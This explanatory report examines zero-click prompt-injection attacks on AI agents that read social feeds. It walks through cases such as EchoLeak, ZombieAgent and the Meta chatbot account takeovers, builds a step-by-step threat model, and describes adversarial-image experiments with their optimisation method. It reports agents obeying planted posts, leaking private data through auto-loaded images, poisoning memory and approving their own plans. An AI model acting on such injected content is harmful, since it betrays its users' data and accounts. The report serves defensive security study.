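# Zero-click attacks on AI agents that read social-media content: threat model, known cases and mitigations

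## What counts as a zero-click attack on an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicks, messages or commands, and software carries them out. People use agents to summarise their social feeds, answer messages and post on their behalf, which requires the agents to read text and images from strangers. A stranger can write a post designed to make an agent send out private data or repost a link while the user does nothing unusual. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack. The term comes from phone hacking, but since 2025 vendors and researchers have applied it to rather different situations, and two security companies give opposite labels to nearly the same attack.

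### How an agent reads a feed

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through her feed and list the replies to a question she posted yesterday. The agent's software gives the model an input containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available actions. The model returns text, part of it in a fixed format that the software can parse, such as a command to open the feed. The software opens the feed with the user's login and captures what appears, which engineers call an observation. It then adds the observation to the input and runs the model again. The software carries out each further action the model returns, such as scrolling down or opening a thread, and repeats the cycle until the model returns a final answer.

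The model only produces text, and the software turns that text into actions on the account, using whatever permissions the user has granted. The agent also reads new material at each step, so a post it reads at the fourth step can change what it does at the fifth.

An agent's software can give the model a feed as text, which it extracts from the page's code or requests from the platform. The text may include words that people can't see on the screen because the browser displays them in white on a white background or in tiny type. *ZombieAgent*, an account by the security company Radware of an attack on ChatGPT, points out that the victim of such a trick sees a harmless email while the model receives the hidden part as plain text.

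Other agents work from screenshots. The software sends a picture of the screen to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. A computer-use agent reads the screen this way and operates the machine by mouse, keyboard or commands. The screenshot leaves out text that the page never displays and everything below the edge of the window. But it includes every visible picture, even profile photographs and advertisements, and a picture can contain words or small pixel changes that people overlook. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, shows an apparently blank image containing text that a model can extract. Some agents use both page text and screenshots, which exposes them to attacks through hidden text and through images.

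### Why a post can work as an instruction

A language model receives everything, from the developer's rules to a stranger's latest post, as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words and, in a vision-language model, pieces of images), and computes a continuation of the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and the training produces only a tendency to favor the user's words, whereas a conventional program would have a rule that no data could break.

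Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that because the model treats everything in its prompt as potential instructions, outside text can cross trust boundaries that the rest of the system respects. Current models refuse many planted instructions, though there is no guarantee that they will, so Park's claim that models are unable to distinguish real user input from planted prompts is too strong.

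Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads for a task, and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. The attack is called indirect because the attacker doesn't type to the model directly. The payload is the part of the post or image meant to change the agent's behaviour. Reddy and Gujral credit Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules.

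SQL injection, an older attack, works in a similar way. A stranger types database commands into a web form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, and by checking that a date field holds a date. Reddy and Gujral point out that free text can't be checked this way. Forbidding models from ever following instructions they find in content would not help much either, since users often want them to follow such instructions. A user might reasonably ask an agent to "do what my landlord's email asks."

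### From phones to AI products

The term "zero-click" got its meaning from phone exploits that involved no language model. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, explain it using the spyware that NSO Group sells to governments. In cases from 2016, targets received text messages with links, and the attacker got into the phone only if the target tapped the link, which made it a one-click exploit. NSO later offered its clients zero-click exploits, which needed no action from the target.

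In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) reported finding a zero-click iMessage exploit on a Saudi activist's phone, and they believed it had been in use since at least February of that year. Beer and Groß worked out the mechanism. To make animated GIFs loop, iMessage processed each incoming GIF well before the phone displayed it, and the code guessed the file's true format from its contents. NSO's supposed GIF was a PDF that triggered an arithmetic error in an old image decoder, which the exploit used to run its own operations. The activist did not have to open the message. Marczak and colleagues list two predecessors: a flaw in WhatsApp calling that NSO used against more than 1,400 phones within two weeks in 2019, and another iMessage exploit in 2020.

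AI features have since widened this older kind of exposure. Google Project Zero (2026) found that Google Messages transcribes incoming audio before the user opens it, so any stranger can send files to a phone's audio decoders, including decoders for rarely used formats. The team needed only two software bugs to take control of the core of a Pixel 9's operating system through an unopened message. The phone decodes the file this early because of an AI feature, but the attack exploits a flaw in the decoder and doesn't involve misleading a model.

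The term "zero-click" came to include attacks on AI models themselves with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. The security startup Aim Security found the flaw and made it public on June 11, 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the company's account of the attack. (Exfiltration means sending private data to the attacker.) The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions for the model. Copilot answers questions by searching the victim's mailbox, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's input, so Ravia's team wrote the email to match questions on many office topics. When the victim later asks about one of these topics, Copilot adds the email to the input alongside internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions, picks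 out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the web address of an image. The program that displays Copilot's answer then tries to load the image, and the request carries the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had three safeguards: a classifier for injected prompts, a filter that removed outside links, and a browser rule about where images may come from. The attack got past all three. Ravia adds that detection is inherently hard because an email with instructions for a model can look just like one with instructions for its recipient.

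Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The attack was demonstrated against a released product, but there is no evidence that criminals used it. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no known exploitation.

In the Copilot attack, "zero-click" referred to how the data reached the attacker. In an earlier version, Copilot's answer contained a link, and the attacker received the data only if the user clicked it. Ravia's team replaced the link with an image because browsers load images automatically. The attack still required the user to ask Copilot something, whereas NSO's iMessage exploit required no such action. Reddy and Gujral's threat model assumes that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally, and the attacker's email has no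 effect until then.

Sources disagree on whether EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. Goldman (2025) reported it as the first known case in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered it an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. *Google Jules*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that zero-click leaks through image loading had appeared in dozens of AI applications over more than two years. Ravia's claim is easier to defend in a narrower form. He argues that in earlier attacks the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious material, or the attacker could extract only restricted data. With EchoLeak, the user asked an ordinary work question and Copilot's search fetched the malicious email.

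Copilot is also a borderline example of an agent, because its only action in the attack was to write an answer. The browser leaked the data when it displayed that answer. An attacker who can extract data this way does not need the model to click or send anything.

The larger difference from the phone exploits is in what goes wrong. In FORCEDENTRY, the decoder did something its programmers never intended, and a programmer can find and correct the faulty line. The audio decoder that Google Project Zero attacked on the Pixel also runs on iPhones and Macs, where an automatic memory-bounds check has so far kept the team from exploiting it. With indirect prompt injection, there is no faulty line to correct. The agent's software fetches the post, passes it to the model and carries out the action the model returns, all as designed. The fault is in the model's choice of action. In case studies by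 the security company TrendAI, the attacks used plain text in a support ticket or a passport image and needed no malicious code. The text passed the firewall as harmless, and the access controls allowed the agent to use the tables because it had permission. TrendAI expects newer models to refuse particular phrasings, but argues that the exposure remains as long as an agent reads an attacker's content and has access to important data.

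### A broad sense and a strict one

An AI agent starts reading only when someone or something triggers it, so "zero-click" can reasonably mean two things. In the broad sense, the attack needs no user action beyond giving the agent an ordinary task. In the strict sense, which is closer to zero-click phone exploits, the attack needs no user action at the time because the agent reads content on its own schedule.

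Most of the AI attacks that made the term popular are zero-click only in the broad sense. EchoLeak takes effect only when the user asks the assistant a question, as do several attacks in AgentFlayer, a collection that the security firm Zenity presented in August 2025. In one of Zenity's attacks, described in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the firm planted a record in a customer database that Salesforce's Einstein assistant could read. When a sales representative asked for the latest cases, the assistant replaced all the customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. Salesforce fixed the flaw in July 2025. In another demonstration, the attacker shares a document with the victim, and when the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, ChatGPT searches the victim's files for access keys instead.

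ZombieAgent, which Radware (2026) announced on January 8, 2026 as a zero-click vulnerability in ChatGPT, also belongs in this category. The attacker sends an email, which has no effect until the user asks ChatGPT to do a task that involves Gmail. ChatGPT then reads the inbox, follows the instructions in the attacker's email and sends private data out through OpenAI's servers before the user sees any reply. In another version, ChatGPT also collected addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same email to each of them. Radware had reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

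The broad sense includes attacks that depend on a user's request, but the user would have made that request anyway. The attacker does not have to provoke it, and a careful user has no reason to hold it back. Zero-click exploits on phones were frightening for the same reasons, and Beer and Groß stress that even people too wary to tap a strange link have no protection. A purist could still object that this sense is too broad, since the user has done something. The attacker also cannot choose when the request comes, and the user is probably at the screen when the attack happens, even if nothing odd appears there.

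### Hard cases

The clearest example of a zero-click attack in the strict sense is one on an agent that checks a feed every few hours. The owner set the timer, perhaps weeks ago, and may be asleep when the agent reads the attacker's post. Many agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, read their feeds this way. An attack on an agent that wakes whenever a message arrives is even more like a zero-click attack on iMessage, because the attacker decides when the agent reads the message.

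If a user opens a discussion page and asks the agent in her browser for a summary, an attack through a comment on that page is zero-click in the broad sense but not the strict one. Researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated this kind of attack in 2025 against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Although the user chose to open the page, she did not choose the attacker's comment, which came along with everyone else's. The zero-click label is much harder to defend if the attacker had to lure her to a page of his own, because the attack then depends on a step she might have refused.

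The same consideration applies to uploaded files, which sources label inconsistently. In his headings, Park calls image attacks zero-click exploits even though they begin when somebody uploads the picture, presumably because the user does nothing after that. He doesn't use the label for document attacks, where the user's part is the same. Radware, in its account of ZombieAgent, calls an attack one-click if the victim has to share the attacker's file with ChatGPT. Radware's label is better because the attack depends on something the user does with the file, which the attacker has to bring about or hope for. If an agent encounters the same picture while scrolling through a feed, the attack is zero-click, because nobody has to upload it.

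One upload can lead to repeated thefts, though. Radware also used a shared file to plant rules in ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts it keeps between conversations. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, including in new chats. Planting the rules took one click, but each later theft required only that the user keep talking to ChatGPT, so anyone counting clicks has to specify the stage.

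Many agents ask for the user's consent before they act. An attack that needs the user to give that consent is not zero-click in either sense, but some agents proceed without an answer. Embrace The Red describes a test in which Google's coding agent Jules visited a web page, followed the instructions planted there and proposed a plan. When the user did not respond, Jules approved the plan itself, at first after 30 seconds and in later versions after two minutes. An attack that relies on this kind of automatic approval is still zero-click, because the user does nothing.

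Some assistants accept a request inside a web address, so an attacker can send out a tampered link that opens the assistant with the attacker's text already entered. The user has to click the link, so this is a one-click attack, like the text messages of 2016, even if she notices little afterwards. It becomes a zero-click attack only if the agent finds the link while reading and follows it without being asked.

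The victims in the last case did nothing, so it looks at first like the purest zero-click attack. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, from June 2026, reports that hackers claimed to have taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on file. The claims coincided with the loss of several prominent accounts, including the Obama White House's and Sephora's. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta had introduced the assistant in March with the power to reset passwords. A Meta spokesman announced a fix on the Monday, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day. Hutchinson (2026), in *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents*, wrote on June 3 that the method reportedly still worked.

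Unlike EchoLeak and ZombieAgent, this attack was used by criminals on real accounts. It was not a zero-click attack on a reader, because the attackers talked to the chatbot themselves instead of planting instructions in a post for it to find, and the account owners were not using it at the time. Willison (2026) doubted that it counted as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to account recovery in a way that let one request complete the whole process. It would have counted as zero-click if the chatbot had been helping an account's rightful owner, had read the comments under her photographs to do so, and had changed the address because of an instruction in a stranger's comment.

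## The threat model: how a post can lead to harm

An attacker who wants to hijack an agent through a social feed can only publish a post, leave a comment, upload an image or buy an advertisement. He doesn't own the site, and he has no access to the user's device, her request, the developer's instructions or the model. The rest of the attack depends on software that other people run, which can stop it at several points.

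### Who the attacker is and what he knows

Papers on web-agent security mostly assume the same kind of attacker, described in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) as a commenter, reviewer, advertiser, seller or forum user. That paper treats the site's owner and the model's provider as trusted, because attacking their own users would damage their reputations. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) counts content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it, even on a reputable site. By that test, nearly everything an agent reads on a social network is untrusted. Posts fetched through the platform's programming interface (API) are as untrusted as those read from the web page, because the same strangers wrote them.

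Some experiments assume a more powerful attacker. In *WebInject* (2025), the attacker can rewrite the source code of the whole page and knows the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Such results are weak evidence of what someone who can only add a comment could do.

How much the attacker needs to know depends on the payload. To steer a model with small pixel changes, an attacker usually needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, built such images using Meta's Llama models, whose parameters anyone can download. The attacker therefore doesn't have to break into anything, but does have to guess which model the victims' agents run. With a payload in plain language, the attacker can work black-box, without the parameters. The black-box attacker in *WAInjectBench* (2025) doesn't know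 the model, the developer's instructions, the user's request or even whether the agent reads text or screenshots.

The attacker can still guess a good deal about what the user will ask the agent to do. Many people will ask for a summary of their feed, so the attacker can write a payload for that request. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a proposed defence for web agents, also allows for attackers who track the user across the web to work out her task.

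### What is at stake

An agent that operates a whole computer puts files and settings at risk. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker 15 goals, including copying the user's login key, deleting a folder of course notes and shutting down a VPN. An agent confined to a browser can still reach any account the user is logged in to. In Villa and Tan's example, an attacker uses a product review to tell a shopping agent to post the user's credit card details as a reply. An agent with access to a bank account could send money.

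On a social network, the attacker may also want the agent to speak in the user's name. If the agent recommends a fraudulent investment to her friends, they have more reason to believe it than if a stranger had recommended it.

Some attacks change how an agent does its task without making it do anything outside that task. A post could lead an agent to write a slanted summary, or a seller could get it to buy an imitation watch instead of the brand the user wanted. Villa and Tan rely on platform moderation and the model's own judgement to handle fake reviews that only sway a purchase. Limits on the agent's permissions don't help against these attacks, because the agent is doing the job its user gave it.

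### From publication to harm

First, the attacker publishes a post. The platform can reject it, remove it later or suspend the account, and it can review advertisements before they run. But moderators may find nothing wrong with a picture that looks ordinary to people.

The feed's ranking then has to select the post for a user who has an agent. Aichberger and colleagues don't test this step in their social-media experiment, which assumes that the altered image appears first in the feed. A real attacker could improve the chances of selection by replying to a popular post or buying an advertisement. The team notes that an attacker could aim the advertisement at the kind of people who use agents. A feed limited to accounts the user follows would exclude most posts by strangers, except for replies and anything the followed accounts reshare.

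Even a post in the feed may not enter the agent's input. It may lie below the edge of the screenshot, or it may be an image when the agent receives only text. The agent's software can also remove content that the task doesn't require, such as comments when the task is to cancel a subscription.

Next, the post has to influence the model. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, but the results vary widely. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model (Dziemian, 2026). But The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested.

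The agent's software must then recognise the model's output as an action, and it discards commands in the wrong format. A developer can also require the user's approval for certain actions, such as opening a terminal.

An accepted action can still fail during execution, for example because the wrong window is active, the user's login has expired, or the agent lacks permission. Developers can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the user's real files. In AgentHijack's 600 trials, the model produced the attacker's text in 507, the software accepted the action in 282, and the computer changed as the attacker intended in 122.

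Finally, the action has to do harm. An attacker can't use a copied password until he receives it. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes OpenAI's check for such transfers in ChatGPT. If the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to an outside address, the software either shows the user the information and asks for consent, or blocks the transmission. On a social network, however, the agent can leak the same information in a direct message or a public reply, and it may need both for legitimate tasks.

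*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also divides attacks into seven stages, but most of them come after the payload has entered the model's input. Its first stage, initial access, covers publication, ranking and entry. Later stages include persistence, in which the payload plants instructions in the agent's memory, and lateral movement, in which it spreads to other systems. According to the paper, attackers may skip or merge stages. This scheme is more useful for describing a long campaign against one victim, while the steps above are better for estimating how many agents a single post will harm.

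### The chance of harm as a product

For one post and one agent, the chance of harm is the product of seven conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1–2) × … × P(step 7 | steps 1–6)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability applies only to the cases that got through the earlier steps, which is easy to get wrong when taking numbers from a paper. In AgentHijack, the software accepted the action in 47% of all trials. If the model had produced the attacker's text in all of those 282 trials, the conditional figure is 282 out of 507, or 56%.

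The table follows one post through a population of 300 million agents. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Step | Condition, given the steps before | Invented probability | Expected number of agents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publication | The platform leaves the post up | 0.5 | 150 million |
| 2. Ranking | The feed selects it for this agent's user | 0.0001 | 15,000 |
| 3. Entry | The agent's software passes it to the model | 0.4 | 6,000 |
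| 4. Influence | The model writes what the attacker wants | 0.05 | 300 |
| 5. Acceptance | The software recognises an action | 0.5 | 150 |
| 6. Execution | The action works as intended | 0.4 | 60 |
| 7. Harm | The user loses something | 0.5 | 30 |

The product is one in ten million, or 30 users harmed. In this example, ranking removes 99.99% of the agents that reach that step, a larger share than any other step removes, including the model's resistance. The real figure could be very different, but an experiment that places the payload on the screen in effect sets the first three factors to 1.

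Designers of defences sometimes set the fourth factor to 1 as well. *Untrusted Content Masking* assumes that an attacker whose content enters the model's input controls the output completely. This is too pessimistic for current models, but it is a sensible design assumption because the protection then doesn't depend on how well the model resists the attack.

### Does one in a million still mean hundreds?

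Aichberger and colleagues concede that their attack succeeds only under certain conditions, but argue that the number of potential targets makes up for this. If agents became as common as chatbots, which have hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems.

The rate has to include every step, because the paper applies it to all users. The paper says the overall success rate may be lower because an agent must encounter the image and must run one of the models the attacker built it for. The one-in-a-million figure presumably allows for both conditions, but it is hypothetical. The experiments covered only the fourth step in the table, measuring how often the model's output exactly matched the attacker's text when the image was already on the screen. A high success rate at that step is compatible with an overall rate of one in a million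 or one in a billion.

The count also depends on the step at which it stops. In the invented example, the first four factors multiply to one in a million, which gives 300 misled models, but only 30 users are harmed.

The hardest condition to meet may be that the agent runs a model the attacker has prepared for. The images failed against a model that the team had left out when building them, and the most popular chatbots run on models whose parameters outsiders can't download. Lukas Aichberger told Scientific American that his team needed access to the model inside the agent (*The New Frontier of AI Hacking*). If 1% of agents ran a model the attacker had prepared for, the other steps together would need a success rate of one in 10,000 to reach one in a million overall. But an attacker can easily publish thousands of posts, and people open their feeds every day, so the chance that at least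 one attack succeeds over a year could be much higher than the chance for a single post.

It also matters whether the failures are independent, meaning that the attack's failure on one agent doesn't change the probability that it fails on the next. Independence doesn't affect the expected number of victims. But if the 300 million agents in the table were independent, the attacker could rely on getting roughly 30 victims, and the chance of getting none would be about one in ten trillion.

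But some factors affect all the agents together. When the platform removes a post, it disappears for everyone, so half of such posts harm nobody and the other half harm about 60 people each. Suppose also that all the agents run the same model, and that the 5% in the table is the chance that the payload works on that model at all. Then 97.5% of posts harm nobody, and the remaining 2.5% harm about 1,200 people each. The average is still 30 people per post, although a typical post harms nobody.

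Real agents probably lie between these extremes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many agents, which would then share the same vulnerabilities. This matters to insurers because they can't spread a risk that hits all their customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses this as accumulation risk, and its examples include prompt injections that spread from agent to agent.

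Repeated attacks on a single model are also not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, where independence would give 38%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and almost every attack fails in others, so a failed attempt suggests that the next one will probably fail too.

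Ordinary testing can't show that an agent's failure rate is below one in a million. If a test makes n independent attack attempts and none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios are treated as a random sample of attacks, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 2.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success, and even that would cover only the kinds of attack in the test. Willison (2026) said of an assistant that had survived 6,000 attempts that this guaranteed nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

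I take the Oxford argument as a good reason not to dismiss a small rate, and as no evidence about what the rate is.

### How a feed differs from email or the attacker's own website

An attacker who uses email needs the victim's address, but the message reaches the chosen mailbox unless a spam filter stops it. On a social network, the attacker needs no address and can reach strangers, but can't choose them because the network's ranking determines who sees the post. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page or document can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, so the attacker's effort doesn't grow with the number of victims.

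Resharing spreads the post to people who don't follow the original poster. A user who follows only people she knows will still see a stranger's picture if a friend reshares it, with the friend's name attached. A hijacked agent could also do the resharing.

An attacker controls the whole page on his own website, but he has to bring the agent there, and a browser can block or distrust an unfamiliar domain. A post on a well-known network gets past any rule that filters content by domain. Villa and Tan call this "cross-site prompting", by analogy with cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a stranger's code runs in visitors' browsers on an otherwise legitimate site. Websites can isolate a stranger's code, but an agent often has to read strangers' text to do its job. The agent's actions are also hard to judge from outside, because the same click command can open a thread, send a message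 or change a privacy setting, depending on the button.

Social networks commonly resize and recompress uploads, which can disturb the small pixel changes in an altered image, whereas an attacker's own server delivers the file intact. Liu and colleagues attribute some of their failed attacks to web rendering, cropping and compression. Scientific American reports that the Oxford images survived resizing and compression, but in the feed experiment the researchers placed the image directly onto screenshots, so no social network had processed it. Re-encoding does not affect a payload written as ordinary text.

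### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

For an attacker to steal data through an agent, the agent must have access to private data, read content that an attacker could have written, and be able to communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Each of these abilities is common and useful by itself, but Willison warns that an attacker can use the content to make the agent collect private data and send it out. He says vendors have usually fixed such leaks by closing the outward channel.

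An agent logged in to a social network can easily have access to strangers' posts, access to the user's private messages, and a way to send data out by replying. Data theft of this kind needs all three, so removing any one prevents it, while training the model only makes it less likely. An agent that reads public posts without logging in, and has no other private data, gives an attacker nothing to steal. A summariser that can't post may still have a way to send data out. EchoLeak used an image that loaded automatically, so the developer has to close such channels as well.

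Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list and widens the third property to include changing anything, such as deleting a file or making a purchase. Meta advises developers to give an agent at most two of the three properties in a session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. In OpenAI's simpler model, an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

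An attacker who wants an agent to post a scam link under its user's name needs no private data. The agent only has to read the attacker's post and be able to write posts. OpenAI's two conditions therefore fit this social-media threat better than Willison's three. Meta's rule covers it only if the developer counts the user's account as a sensitive system, which seems the right way to read the rule.

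Meta acknowledges that its rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Agents that check a feed on a timer have this problem, since the user may be asleep when the request arrives.

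## Experiments with subtly altered images

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes, computed with a model's help, that alters the model's output while the image looks normal to people. For more than a decade, researchers have used such changes to make image classifiers mistake one object for another. An agent's output can be a command, so the same technique could turn a holiday photograph in a feed into an instruction that people don't notice. In four experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested such images on agents that read screenshots and reported success rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as success and how much the attacker knew in advance about the model and the screen.

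### How an attacker computes the changes

A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The model's output depends on these numbers, so anyone with the model's parameters can calculate whether raising or lowering each one slightly would make a particular output more probable. The attacker chooses the text the model should write, which for an agent is usually a command in the format its software accepts. A program then adjusts the pixels slightly to make that text more probable, recalculates, and repeats this many times.

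The program needs a score for how far the model still is from writing the attacker's text. Aichberger and colleagues use the standard cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. The loss is zero when the model is certain to write the text, and it grows as the text becomes less probable. In simplified form, their objective is:

minimise over δ: the average of −log P(y | p, s + δ)

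subject to: |δᵢ| ≤ ε inside the patch, and δᵢ = 0 outside it

Here y is the attacker's text, p is the written part of the model's input (including the user's task), s is the screenshot and δ is the pixel changes. The average covers every combination of task and screen that the attacker includes in the search. Searching with only one combination is easy, but the resulting pixel changes may not work for any other.

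The limit ε keeps the image looking normal. In the team's social-media experiment, ε was 25, so no colour value changed by more than about a tenth of its full range. The changes are zero outside the patch because someone who posts a picture controls only the rectangle where it appears.

An agent's software makes the search harder. It usually shrinks the screenshot before passing it to the model, and it may also run a screen parser, which draws numbered boxes around buttons and icons so that the model can refer to them. The attacker's changes have to survive the shrinking without disturbing the boxes, and the model has to write the command in exactly the right format. The published objective also includes these conditions.

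### Earlier attacks on models with tools

Aichberger and colleagues describe 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues on "image hijacks" as an earlier step towards their own attack. These altered images made a model with access to tools do what an attacker wanted, such as emailing him private data. The experiments fed the image straight into the model. On an agent's screen, the same image would be one region among many, and it might appear only after the agent had taken several steps.

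In a paper first posted in June 2024, Wu and colleagues attacked agents that read web pages. Their images misled a separate model that captions pictures for the agent, so the agent acted on a false description. The Oxford team instead chose to make the agent produce the whole command. They had found that attacks that only steer an agent often fail because the agent can't write a working malicious program by itself.

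### The experiment with a Bluesky post

The team, from the University of Oxford and Johannes Kepler University Linz, published its study in March 2025. The researchers used Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment in which agents carry out everyday tasks on a Windows computer. In most tests, the agent ran on the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The researchers put altered images in a desktop background and in a post on the social network Bluesky.

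The post always came first in the feed, the best position for an attacker, with different posts below it. Its picture was large. According to the paper, it filled about a seventh of the screen, though the dimensions given (900 by 900 pixels on a screen of 3239 by 2159) work out closer to a ninth.

The team built images for two target outputs. One would open a terminal and run a command that exhausted the computer's memory. The other would open a pornographic website, standing in for any site an attacker might choose. A trial counted as a success only if the model's output matched the attacker's text exactly. The table gives the results for the Bluesky post as shares of trials.

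| Test | Memory attack, temperature 0 | Memory attack, temperature 1 | Website attack, temperature 0 | Website attack, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image built for one task and screen, same task and screen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same kind of image, new tasks | 0.57 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Same kind of image, new screens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Universal image, new tasks and new screens | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
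| Universal image, new tasks and screens, different parser | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Universal image, met after several steps on a new screen | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At 0, it always takes the model's most probable next token, while at 1 it draws the token at random according to the model's probabilities. An exact match is harder at 1 because a single wrong random draw prevents it. The memory attack's text was 33 tokens long, so even if the model had a 99.1% chance of getting each token right, it would write the whole text correctly only about 75% of the time.

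An image built for one screen failed every time the posts below it changed, as the zeros in the third row show. This would rule out most real attacks, because real feeds change all the time. To get around this, the team built "universal" images using 12 tasks and 12 screens together, which took far more computation. The paper's most impressive result is that these images succeeded on every attempt at temperature 0 when tested on 12 new tasks and 12 new screens.

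But the new tasks, which included setting a half-hour timer and drawing a red circle in Paint, had little to do with the feed. Bluesky just happened to be open on the screen. The last row of the table is closer to the threat this report covers. The agent started from an empty desktop with a request to summarise the latest content on the site, and it took between one and ten steps to get there. The researchers then placed the image on screenshots of the feed and let the model continue. Its input now included a record of its earlier actions, and the success rates on new screens fell to 67% and 42% at temperature 0.

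The temperature-1 figures in that row are less reliable. The agent reached the site in only one of five runs at that setting, so the figures presumably rest on that run alone. The paper correctly describes the images as remaining effective across steps, but the 100% figure does not come from the row for an agent reading a feed.

The team tested different models only with the desktop background and the memory attack. They built one image for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it worked on each at least 91% of the time, even at temperature 1. It never worked on a fourth version, the base 90-billion-parameter model, which they had left out of the search for the image, even though the search had included the instruction-tuned version of that model. The image made the attacker's text slightly more probable on the fourth model, but not enough for the model to write it.

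All of these figures measure output text. The team reasoned that the agent's software would carry out any correctly formatted command, which is plausible for the agent they used because it could run free-form Python code. They also suggested that such an image could spread if hijacked agents reposted it, but left that for later work.

### From output text to real changes

In *AgentHijack*, from September 2026, Liu and colleagues let the agent carry out its commands and then checked the computer. They combined their 15 attack goals with two web pages and four harmless tasks, and ran each combination once on five openly available models. The overall rates, in the last row of the table, hide large differences between the models:

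| Model | Attacker's text produced | Action accepted | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 trials | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 real changes. Without it, the overall rate would be 11.5%. UI-TARS best shows why text alone is a poor measure of danger, because it produced the attacker's text every time but never did any damage.

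Many attacks failed because the agents made basic errors. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same action. Aguvis often wrote explanations or broken commands, and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting. A more capable agent might lose this accidental protection, because it would carry out the attacker's command as reliably as the user's. But it might also be better at recognising that the command is unrelated to its task. The study can't separate these effects, since all five models are small by current standards.

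In one successful trial, the agent opened a terminal as soon as it saw the page, copied the target file to the attacker's folder, and then went back to the user's task of installing a program called tmux. A user who checked only whether tmux was installed would have found nothing wrong.

The first column of the table is somewhat uncertain because the paper calls its text measure "offline" (taken from stored screenshots) in one place but reports it for the live trials in another. If the text hits come partly from stored screenshots, then some of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% is due to the move to a live page, and less of it to the software's strictness. The 20.3% figure doesn't have this problem because the researchers checked the state of the computer itself.

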